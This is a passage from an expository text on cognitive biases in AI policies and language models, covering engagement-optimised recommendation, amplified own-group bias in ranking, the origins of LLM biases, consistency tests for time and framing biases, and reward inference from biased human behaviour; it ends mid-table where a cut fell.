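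In their model, a user looks at one item after another. With probability p an item is so tempting that the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the user's deliberate side decides whether to stay. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability q. An item is worth v on average while it wants more and nothing afterwards, and every item takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. The user therefore sees 1/(1 − q) wanted items on average, followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones:

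items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table works this out for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As tempting as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
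| More satisfying | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the last two rows. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, the content that produces the longest sessions is worth nothing to the user. Engagement climbs steadily as p rises to that point, then falls to zero because the user foresees a bad session and stops visiting.

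Temptation can also come with higher quality. If v rises by 0.8 × p, the user's value peaks at 6 when p = 0.5. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.90, where the user's value is back to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the harm in their model comes entirely from treating time spent as a measure of preference. They also assume that users really want what their deliberate side wants. This is reasonable for late-night scrolling, but it is a modelling choice, as is favouring the driver's lunchtime or bedtime preferences. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe the wider difficulty as algorithms that predict one thing when their designers hope for another.

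Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, looked for evidence of this in people's tendency to favour their own group. They asked 981 people to choose films recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested a race and gender. To vary haste, they gave some participants 5 minutes and a countdown in milliseconds, and others 15 minutes and a slow clock. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and 1.4 points when not.

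Agan and colleagues then trained a ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the others, compared with about 1 position for the one trained on unhurried choices.

Ranking can turn a small preference into a large difference. Suppose people pick 21% of the films that their own group recommends and 18% of the rest, and the films are otherwise alike. An algorithm that sorts by predicted choice rate will put every film their group recommends above all the others.

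A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. Their own-group preference was 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 when not, and neither was statistically significant. The algorithms still ranked own-group films higher, by 3.3 and 1.9 positions respectively. Agan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in individual choices. The algorithms could also have learned chance patterns in their training data and applied them to every new user. Agan (2025) has since registered a further online experiment under the same title.

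The researchers also studied Facebook, where people react to posts quickly but think longer about whom to add as a friend. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.2 positions higher. Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable difference. The same comparison by religion, with 200 users in India, found a gap of 1.1 positions in News Feed.

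These results fit the idea that algorithms learn more bias from hasty behaviour, but the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways. The researchers also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but for suggested friends they asked only how familiar the person was, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Agan and colleagues also recorded which posts some US users had recently reacted to. Friends of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten that they had reacted to. If News Feed learns from those reactions, the gap could widen over time.

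### Where language models get their biases

A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then *finetune* it on a smaller set of instructions and good answers. People wrote much of the text used in both stages, so the model could learn a human bias from either.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping datasets. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and scored the results on 32 biases, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

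Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. They grouped the models in different ways and scored each grouping with a standard measure of how well the models form groups, which has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They found the same ordering in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned.

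Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The comparison supports this, but 0.104 is a low score, so most of the variation between models comes from something else. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text.

Finetuning matters too, because many of the biases barely show without it. On one test of whether the believability of a conclusion affects judgements of an argument's logic, both models scored close to 0 after pretraining. After their original finetuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Most of the swapped versions kept the direction of their pretrained model. Pretraining seems to determine the direction of a model's bias, and ordinary finetuning makes the bias show.

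Finetuning aimed directly at a bias can have a much larger effect, as in the drop from 42.4% to 1.8% that Horter and colleagues found. Itzhak and colleagues used general instruction data, so their result doesn't show that biased feedback is harmless.

Learning from human text also doesn't guarantee a human pattern of choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered language models a choice between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount later. An agent that discounts exponentially or hyperbolically becomes more willing to wait as the extra payment grows and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show this pattern. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) suggests that other kinds of discount function may describe AI agents better than the ones economists use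 for people.

There is less evidence on loss aversion. Itzhak and colleagues tested for it, but their main results combine all 32 biases they studied, so they don't show how strongly a model weighs losses. The next section covers how to measure a single bias in a trained policy.

### Demonstrations written by a language model

Some researchers have used language models in place of human demonstrators. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues asked GPT-4 to play a person in four simple games, collected ten answers for each situation, and trained policies to imitate them. Their reason was that human data are expensive and that standard reinforcement learning can't easily produce behaviour such as preference reversals.

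The training is a form of behavioural cloning. For each state, the algorithm estimates how often GPT-4 chose each action. A small neural network outputs action probabilities, and training reduces the squared difference between these probabilities and the estimated frequencies. As with cross-entropy, the loss is lowest when the policy matches the frequencies in the data.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning also accepted any positive offer. GPT-4 played the second player, Jerry, under two descriptions. The table shows how often it accepted under each.

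| Offer to Jerry | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 to $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A human called Jerry" | 0% | 20% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jerry "cares a lot about fairness" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

Coletta and colleagues trained a proposer against each imitation of Jerry. The players settled on $8 for the proposer and $2 for Jerry with the ordinary Jerry, and near an even split with the fair Jerry. The researchers compare this with studies in which people often reject offers below $3.

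The $8 and $2 split is hard to reconcile with the acceptance rates. If the imitating policy copied those rates exactly, the proposer would earn an average of $1.60 by offering $2 and $6.30 by offering $3. Either the imitating policy accepted $2 more often than GPT-4 did, or the proposer had not found its best offer. The fair Jerry is also a strange model of fairness, since he usually refuses an offer of half the money but always accepts an offer of all of it.

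The second game was based on the marshmallow experiment, in which a child can have one treat now or two later. GPT-4 never waited two hours when role-playing a two-year-old, waited 20% of the time as a three-year-old, and always waited as a four- or five-year-old. The original study tested 32 nursery-school children aged three to five. Most did not wait when they could see the treats, and about 75% waited when they couldn't. GPT-4's prompt left out whether the treats were visible, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

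In the third game, someone who has just won or lost $5 can bet another $5, at odds that are even or favour the earlier winner. GPT-4 often declined the second bet as the winner and accepted it as the loser, which fits prospect theory's prediction that people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. However, with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the theory predicts that the winner will refuse even a 70% chance of doubling the money, and GPT-4 accepted that bet every time. The game can't test loss aversion, because every outcome is a gain or zero for the winner and a loss or zero for the loser, so the loss-aversion parameter λ has no effect on the choice.

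In the last game, about procrastination, a student has four days to write a report and must miss a film on the day they write it. The films get better each day. GPT-4 wrote the report later when playing students with lower grades, which matches a study of 379 undergraduates that linked procrastination to lower grades. But the prompt told GPT-4 that grades measure a student's commitment to academic work, which largely revealed the expected answer. When the deadline was ten days away, simulated students with higher grades were no longer more likely to write the report on the first day.

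Coletta and colleagues changed details of the marshmallow game to check whether GPT-4 was just repeating famous results. Playing a five-year-old, GPT-4 sensibly refused to wait two years for a second sweet, but it was willing to wait two months. They present the work as an initial exploration. It shows that cloning can transfer a language model's simulated human biases to a new policy, but gives only rough evidence that those biases match people's.

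*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared the individual choices of 110 people and two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, as they chose between the same two options 100 times. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. The risky option lost 0.1 points on average, but people chose it 71% of the time and the models 74 to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received the history. People and models both behaved as if they gave too little weight to the rare loss.

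The models and the people reached these similar averages in different ways. Right after a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option, but one round later they had almost entirely gone back to it. People were most willing to take the risk three rounds after the loss, then gradually became more cautious. Across four tasks, a rule of picking whatever paid more in the last round matched 78 to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of the people's. A policy cloned from these models would take about as many risks overall as a person, but at different times.

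## Testing a learned policy for a particular bias

A trained policy is easier to test than a person because a tester can put it in the same situation thousands of times without tiring it, and can often read its action probabilities directly. *Personalized Detection of Cognitive Biases in Actions of Users from Their Logs* (2022) detects biases in people's behaviour by computing a norm for their logged actions and checking whether each person consistently departs from it, an approach that also works for policies.

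The norm can be the best possible action, but then the tester has to know what the policy should be achieving. Consistency is a weaker norm that needs less knowledge. The tester finds two situations that differ only in something that shouldn't matter and compares the policy's choices in them.

### Shifting a choice in time

Let P(sooner | d) be the probability that a policy chooses $100 in d days over $110 one day later. It seems natural to require the same probability for every d, but a perfectly consistent chooser with some noise would fail that test. For a Boltzmann-rational exponential discounter, the log-odds of choosing the $100, log(P / (1 − P)), are:

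β × γ^d × (100 − γ × 110)

As d grows, γ^d shrinks, the two payments matter less, and noise moves the choice towards even odds. But β and γ^d are always positive, so the sign depends only on the last bracket, which doesn't contain d. Delay therefore moves the choice frequency towards one half but never past it. With a tolerance ε for chance, a policy fails the time test if there are two delays d₁ and d₂ for which:

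P(sooner | d₁) ≥ ½ + ε and P(sooner | d₂) ≤ ½ − ε

The table applies this to the four discounters from the section on impatience, with β = 0.1 per dollar.

| Discounting | Chooses $100 now | Chooses $100 in 30 days | Crosses one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.389 | 0.476 | No |
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | 0.769 | 0.500 | No |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.989 | 0.495 | Barely |
| Present-biased, b = 0.75, γ = 0.99 | 0.862 | 0.379 | Yes |

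In the second row, a simple comparison of frequencies is misleading because the frequency falls by 27 percentage points even though this chooser always values the $100 more. A failed test is also evidence about the policy, but not necessarily about the people it learned from, because pooling demonstrations from consistent people can produce a reversal.

The test is weak at detecting the hyperbolic discounter's preference reversal. The discounter's choice frequency never falls below 0.494 at any delay, so a test with a tolerance of 0.01 would miss the reversal, and a tester would need about 27,000 sampled choices for a 95% confidence interval to exclude one half. The reversal is obvious if the tester can read the policy's probabilities directly or if the policy always takes its most probable action.

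A stricter test detects hyperbolic discounting sooner. It checks whether each extra day multiplies the log-odds by the same number, γ, as it does under exponential discounting. For the hyperbolic discounter, the first day multiplies them by 0.30, the second by 0.44 and the third by 0.51. However, this test requires the noise to have exactly the Boltzmann form, whereas the crossing test assumes only that the policy chooses the option it values more at least half the time.

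The shift must also change only the date. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) simulates an agent that believes the risk of the task ending is high at first and then falls. The agent collects a small reward nearby and later moves away to a larger one. A changing risk like this can make a preference reversal sensible. Suppose a payer has a 20% chance of going bankrupt tomorrow but only a 2% chance on any given day next month. Someone with no impatience who is offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the $110 at $88 and takes the $100. If the same choice is moved to next month and the payer survives until then, the $110 is worth $107.80, so the same person would rather wait the extra day.

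### Describing the same outcomes as gains or losses

Suppose a policy manages an account holding $100 and can toss a coin to win $150 or lose $100. In a second description, the account is empty and the policy can take $100 or toss a coin for $250 or nothing. In both cases it ends up with $100 if it declines the toss, and with $250 or $0 if it accepts. The consistency condition is:

|P(toss | loss description) − P(toss | gain description)| ≤ ε

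At β = 0.05 per dollar, an unbiased policy accepts the toss 78% of the time under either description. A policy with λ = 2.25 and linear value also accepts 78% of the time when both outcomes are described as gains, but only 13% of the time when one is described as a loss. A policy that avoids ending up with nothing may refuse often, but it refuses equally often under both descriptions, so it passes the test.

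The pair has to include a gamble that mixes gains and losses, because otherwise λ has no effect on which option is better. The tester should also vary the order of the options, because Horowitz and Plonsky found that language models, GPT-4o mini in particular, somewhat favoured whichever option came first.

This test works only if the policy's input contains something that can be described differently. A policy for the windscreen that receives only the time and the weather can't respond to wording, though it may still have learned from loss-averse drivers.

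### Estimating the size of a bias

A consistency test shows whether a policy has the bias, but not how strong the bias is. To measure its strength, the tester records the policy's choices among options with known payoffs, then finds the values of k, b or λ, together with β, that make those choices most probable.

For the account example, the calculation is short. With linear value, the log-odds of accepting the toss are β × (75 − 50 × λ) under the loss description and β × 25 under the gain description. Dividing one by the other removes β:

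λ = (3 − loss log-odds / gain log-odds) / 2

Acceptance rates of 13% and 78% correspond to log-odds of about −1.875 and 1.25, which give λ = 2.25. If the tester samples 100 choices under each description and observes exactly these rates, the 95% interval for λ is about 2.0 to 2.8.

The present-bias factor is harder to estimate. Take the present-biased policy in the table and suppose the tester already knows that γ is 0.99.

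| Choices sampled at each of the two delays | 95% interval for b (true value 0.75) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41–0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.70–0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.74–0.76 |

With 100 choices at each delay, the tester could tell that the policy is present-biased but not whether the bias is mild or extreme. A tester who doesn't know γ needs a third delay and gets wider intervals.

Before relying on a fit, the tester should check *parameter recovery* by simulating policies with known parameters, giving them the same menu, and seeing whether the fitting procedure returns those parameters. If it doesn't, the menu may be too uninformative. For instance, no amount of data will separate λ from β if all the outcomes are losses. Another example is the parked-car weights, which Banerjee and colleagues couldn't recover well.

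Logs of when a policy completes a task are also a poor basis for estimating b. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) describes a task that varies randomly in difficulty from day to day and that people tend to finish close to the deadline. On this task, a consistent person behaves almost identically to someone with b = 0.7 who faces a different distribution of difficulty. Dated choices with known payoffs avoid this problem.

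Recovery shows that the procedure works when the model is right, but not that the model suits this policy. An algorithm will return a best-fitting k even if the policy doesn't discount in any regular way, which was true of most of the language models in *Sparks of Rationality*. The tester should therefore also check whether the fitted model predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

### Checking every case or only a sample

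In a small decision process, a tester can check every case by *backward induction*, working out values from the last decision back to the first. The gym example has only two real decisions, whether to buy the membership and whether to exercise afterwards. If the rewards are known, the tester can calculate what every exponential discounter would do.

Such a person may waste a membership through noise. But if exercising looks worthwhile at the gym, they go home less than half the time, and if it doesn't, they buy less than half the time. Over all values of γ and β, the highest possible probability of buying a membership and then going home is 43%, which occurs at γ = 0 and β ≈ 0.21. This gives a property to check:

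P(buy, then go home) ≤ 0.43

The naive planner with β = 1 does this with probability 0.50, so it can't be an exponential discounter with Boltzmann noise. The sophisticated planner does it with probability 0.28 and passes, so passing the test doesn't prove that a policy is consistent. If the tester can read the policy's probabilities at both decisions, the check is exact. Otherwise, the tester needs about 220 trial runs for the 95% interval around an observed 50% to exclude 43%.

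A neural policy may accept more inputs than anyone could list, so the tester has to sample pairs of matched situations. If 300 random pairs contain no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of pairs drawn in the same way would fail. The tester learns little about situations that the sampling method rarely produces, which may include the ones where the bias matters most.

*Model checking* is one tool for the exhaustive version. A program examines all the behaviour of a mathematical model to prove or refute a property. Most properties concern one run at a time, such as never reaching an unsafe state, but a test over matched situations compares several runs. A property that compares runs is called a *hyperproperty*. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) develops a language for stating hyperproperties of decision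 processes and shows that no algorithm can decide every property in that language.

Two restrictions make the problem manageable. The first is to fix the policy, which leaves no choices open and so turns the decision process into a *Markov chain*, for which *HyperPCTL* (2018) provides a checking algorithm. The second is to limit what the property can compare. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) allow comparisons between the probabilities of events, including the same event from two different starting states, and can often check them in polynomial time.

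Gerlach and colleagues also show why a tolerance is useful. A standard method for getting a fair result from a biased coin is to toss it twice, using the first result if the two differ and starting again if they match. Gerlach and colleagues applied this method to a coin whose bias could change between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss. They used their program to show that the two results are not always equally likely, but that their probabilities never differ by more than 0.1. The time and framing tests have the same form, with two starting situations in place of two results. For systems too large to check exhaustively, *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL** (2022) estimates whether such properties hold from sampled runs.

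Very little of this work has dealt with cognitive biases. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) translated three small models of human thinking into a form that a model checker can read. The models simulate choosing whether to eat or drink, recalling facts, and solving a water-jug puzzle. Ganeriwala and colleagues were interested in whether each model completes its task and whether it stops. They translated the models by hand, left out the random parts of memory, and did not run the automated verification.

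In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) represent confirmation bias as a stubbornness number for each belief. A learner with a stubbornness of 3 ignores evidence against the belief until it has appeared three times. They prove that stubborn learners can fail to find the truth in cases where unbiased learners succeed, because each piece of evidence may appear only once. The failure disappears if every piece of evidence keeps recurring. These proofs apply to rules that the researchers wrote down, not to policies trained on data.

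*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that calculate, to any desired precision, how well a prospect-theory chooser could do in a decision process. In its example, a safe bet has a 95% chance of €20. A risky bet has a 51% chance of a €50 gain, a 5% chance of no change and a 44% chance of a €5 loss. The risky bet is worth more on average, €23.30 against €19, but its prospect-theory value is lower, 10.19 against 11.07. Cubuktepe and Topcu had earlier computed policies that combine prospect theory with safety requirements, in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (2018). A tester could compare a trained policy with the output of either method, but both were designed to find good policies for a prospect-theory chooser, not to detect such a chooser.

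### Measuring the shortfall from the best action

If the tester knows the true rewards, a more direct measure is how much value the policy gives up. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the *rational value loss* of an action as the difference between the best available action value and its own:

loss(s, a) = max Q*(s, a′) − Q*(s, a)

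Q* is the true value of an action in the environment where the policy will operate, assuming the best choices from then on. For the winter driver, leaving the glass bare has a loss of −3 − (−4) = 1, and taking the bus on a frozen morning has a loss of 2. The *expected rational value risk* is the sum of the expected losses over all steps of an episode.

Since the environment where a policy will be used is often unknown in advance, Qian and colleagues calculate the same quantity from training episodes and study the difference between the two values, which they call the *rational risk gap*. They split this gap into an *extrinsic* part, which comes from differences between the training environment and the real one, such as when a policy trained in a cold town operates in a mild one, and an *intrinsic* part, which comes from learning from a limited number of episodes.

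They prove an upper limit for each part. The limit on the extrinsic gap grows with the distance between the two environments' transition probabilities and starting states, and with the square of the episode length. The limit on the intrinsic gap grows with the flexibility of the class of value functions the algorithm can learn, and one of its terms shrinks with more training episodes.

The experiments used a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns action values, on two small grid games. In one, a taxi collects and delivers passengers, and in the other, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. The game sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training, but not in the final test. The gap grew as the share of random actions in training rose from 0 to 70%.

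At a 10% share, penalising large network weights reduced the gap from 35 to 15 in the taxi game and from 207 to 150 in the cliff game, averaged over five runs. The evidence on weight penalties is mixed, although Qian and colleagues report full agreement with their theory. Two of the five penalty strengths barely changed the cliff result, and the unpenalised taxi result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 23).

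The gap can be zero even when a policy is irrational. For example, a policy that leaves the windscreen bare every night loses 1 each night both in training and afterwards, so its gap is zero. The expected risk does reflect this error, but calculating it requires the true action values. Qian and colleagues therefore also define a practical version based on the values the algorithm has learned. Under this version, a policy that always takes the action with the highest learned value scores zero however wrong those values are, so it can't detect a bias in the learned values.

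Even if Q* is known exactly, the loss doesn't identify the bias. The drivers in the first section with distorted beliefs, rewards or discounting all leave the glass bare, so each loses exactly 1 an evening. Random error also adds to the loss, and the unbiased driver with β = 1 loses 0.27 an evening because of it. Rational value loss is therefore useful for finding where a policy does badly, but the matched tests are better for identifying the cause.

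### Optimal behaviour that looks like loss aversion

An unbiased policy can look loss-averse if some losses are irreversible. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies an agent that maximises discounted reward but stops permanently if its wealth reaches zero. In the main example, a safe action adds 1 to its wealth. A risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95, and reaching zero wealth carries a penalty of 100.

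The best policy takes the safe action whenever wealth is below 30, because a single loss would then ruin the agent. A tester who didn't know about the ruin point would conclude that λ is above 1.39, because under linear prospect theory the risky action is worth less than 1 only when λ exceeds that value. With ample wealth, the same agent always takes the risky action.

Worsening circumstances have the opposite effect. In another example, the safe action loses 16 each time, while the risky one wins 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50. The risky action loses more on average, but the best policy takes it when wealth is 16 or less, because the safe action would lead to certain ruin. Together, the two examples resemble prospect theory's prediction that people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses. In all 69 worsening environments that Chen tested, the best policy took the risky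 action in the state closest to ruin.

Chen also calculated how much an agent's future value falls after a loss, relative to how much it rises after a win. Far from ruin, this ratio settles at:

(z^(−m) − 1) / (1 − z), where z is between 0 and 1 and γ × [p × z + (1 − p) × z^(−m)] = 1

Here p is the chance of winning and m is the size of the loss divided by the size of the win. In the first example, m is 1.25, z is 0.60 and the ratio is 2.23, close to Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25. Most of the ratio comes from the possibility of ruin, because making the loss and the win equal in size lowers it only to 2.14. The formula closely matched 343 simulated environments, and an agent that learned by trial and error arrived at similar values.

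The ratio's resemblance to 2.25 is less meaningful than it looks, because the ratio depends heavily on the chance of winning. With equal stakes, it goes from 1.55 to 4.34 as p goes from 0.55 to 0.80. It also describes the agent's value function rather than its choices, since the agent takes all of these gambles when it is far from ruin. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of the psychological λ.

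A limit on how much an agent can lose may also make it look reckless. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI assistant whose user leaves once their accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. The user's satisfaction is at 10, and one round remains.

| The assistant's action | Possible changes in satisfaction | Average | Average if it can lose at most 10 |
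|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant's score can't fall below zero, so a loss of 100 counts no more than a loss of 10, and the extreme answer becomes the best one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define several attitudes to risk as inequalities that a tester could check. An agent is risk-neutral if it picks the action with the best average outcome, survival-seeking if it picks the action most likely to let it continue, and risk-seeking if it picks the action that would be best if all bad outcomes were ignored. Choosing the extreme answer meets the definition of risk-seeking, although the assistant is only maximising its expected score.

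To rule out these explanations, a tester can repeat the same gamble when the agent has more in reserve. Chen's agent stops refusing it once a loss is survivable, whereas someone who weighs every loss 2.25 times as much as an equal gain keeps refusing. The framing test also helps, because changing the description doesn't change how close the agent is to ruin. Giving the agent extra money changes both that and the reference point.

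### Human averages without human choices

Researchers often test language models with a *battery*, a large set of questions covering many biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on judgement and decision scenarios developed from 220 written by psychologists, and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3% of cases. Such a rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that picks at random between two answers gives the biased answer half the time. Matched versions of each question would provide the baseline.

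Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose test batteries that would profile a model's tendencies instead of giving it a single score. They want to borrow the methods of psychological testing, such as weighting questions by how well they distinguish respondents, but warn against reusing its questionnaires. Some human tests give unreliable results with language models, and a model's description of its own traits can differ sharply from its behaviour. Models may also have seen published questions in training, so Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend generating new scenarios automatically.

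Even a well-designed set of tests can mislead if it compares only averages. In Horowitz and Plonsky's repeated-choice experiment, language models chose an option with a rare loss of 10 points about as often as people did, but they more consistently picked whichever option had given more points in the last round. That rule selects the risky option in about 90% of rounds without estimating any probabilities, because the loss occurs in only 10% of them.

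The difference was clearer in another task. One option gave 6 points or nothing with equal probability, and the other gave 9 when the first gave nothing, and nothing otherwise. The second option averaged 4.5 points against the first's 3, but it gave more in only half of the rounds. People chose it 65% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it 61% of the time when every prompt included a full table of past results, but the other three combinations of model and prompt stayed between 50 and 53%. When the history was available only as an ordinary conversation, every choice by both models matched the last-round rule, compared with 58% of people's choices. Both are small models from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

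A stricter test compares choice rates separately according to what has just happened:

|P(risky | event k rounds ago, policy) − P(risky | event k rounds ago, people)| ≤ ε for each k

In this condition, people and the models differed even one round after the rare loss of 10. People became more likely to switch options, whichever one they had just chosen. Those who had chosen the risky option left it 33% of the time, compared with 22% after an ordinary round. Those who had chosen the safe option moved to the risky one 58% of the time, compared with 48%, even though the risky option had just paid −10. None of the models showed this pattern.

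## What goes wrong when a bias is treated as noise

A tester who knows the payoffs can detect a bias by comparing people's choices with them, but a program that infers rewards doesn't have the payoffs. It usually models the human as Boltzmann-rational, so it treats every departure from the best choice as random.

Suppose a person values option A above option B by 1, but a bias adds 2 to B's value when they choose. The person acts as if B were better by 1, so at β = 1 they choose A only 27% of the time. A learner that allows for noise but not for bias concludes that B really is better by 1. More data makes the learner more confident in this wrong answer, as its 95% interval for B's advantage narrows from about 0.56 to 1.44 after 100 choices to about 0.96 to 1.04 after 10,000.

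A lower assumed β protects the learner for a while. Suppose the learner considers two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1, and initially gives them equal probability. Each choice of B multiplies the odds in B's favour by exp(β), and each choice of A divides them by exp(β). The table shows the learner's resulting probability that B is better.

| Assumed β | After 10 choices (3 A, 7 B) | After 100 choices (27 A, 73 B) |
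|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 61% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

If β is reduced tenfold, the learner needs ten times as much data to become equally confident in the wrong answer. At β = 0 it learns nothing, and no positive value makes it favour A. A negative value would make it favour A, but the learner would then draw the wrong conclusion from every choice that the bias had not affected.

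A weaker bias does less harm. If it added only 0.5 to B, the person would choose A 62% of the time. The learner would get the order right but estimate the difference as 0.5 instead of 1.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

Chan and colleagues measured the harm with simulated people, whose true rewards they could set. They generated 20 random decision processes with 10 states and two actions each. Leaving any of three states earned a reward, and each of these rewards could take four values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 64 candidates, so any error came from the behaviour or the learner's model of the person rather than from approximation.

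The score was the *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives the true reward function. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over 64 candidates has a loss of ln 64, or 4.16. One that is confident in a wrong candidate, and so gives the true one a probability of 0.1%, has a loss of 6.9.

When the learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 but the person had a different bias, the loss rose so much that the learner could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. The choice of human model mattered far more than which bias the person had. Some of the increase in loss probably comes from the high β, since a lower value would have kept the learner closer to its prior.

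A second test used a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewards. A person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the larger, more distant reward and walks to the smaller one nearby. A learner that assumes the person's mistakes are random infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

The human model doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise. Chan and colleagues also had a learner assume heavy discounting when the person had a short planning horizon, and vice versa. Although these biases differ, both assumptions led to better inferences than the noise model did. This is encouraging because published estimates of b and λ vary widely, but the learner still has to assume roughly the right kind of bias.

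### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias can make the reward easier to infer. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. The best results came from strong optimism (ω = 3.16), followed by a distortion that makes a 90% chance look like 55% (n = 0.1) and Boltzmann noise (β = 10). This comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder.

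The explanation is that behaviour is informative only if it would have been different under another reward. *Mutual information* measures this:

I(θ; π) = H(θ) − H(θ | π)

Here θ stands for the unknown rewards and π for the person's policy. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula measures how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the rewards. The reduction is zero if the person would act the same way whatever the rewards were.

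Suppose the winter driver gets frost every other night. An ideal driver covers the windscreen whenever scraping costs more than 7.5, so a program can't tell a cost of 8 from a cost of 10 using a log of when the windscreen was covered. A driver with β = 1 in the evening covers it on 55% of nights if the cost is 8 and on 73% if it is 10, so the program can tell them apart with a long enough log. It needs the right cost if the driver moves to a town with frost on two nights in five, where covering the windscreen is worthwhile at a cost of 10 but not at 8.

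Chan and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational person's policy can reveal the reward completely when a perfect chooser's policy reveals nothing about it. In their example, one action gives a reward that is a whole number between 1 and N, and the other gives zero. A perfect chooser always takes the first action, whatever the number is. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a slightly different probability for each number, so the number can be worked out from the policy.

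The proof assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly. At β = 1, a person whose number is 5 takes the worse action 6.7 times in a thousand, and a person whose number is 6 takes it 2.5 times in a thousand. Telling these two people apart could easily take more than a thousand observations.

A driving simulation tested a bias, a limited planning horizon, without noise. The simulated driver wanted to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed.

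| Planning horizon | Information gained (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (maximum 1) | Performance with the inferred reward (best is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
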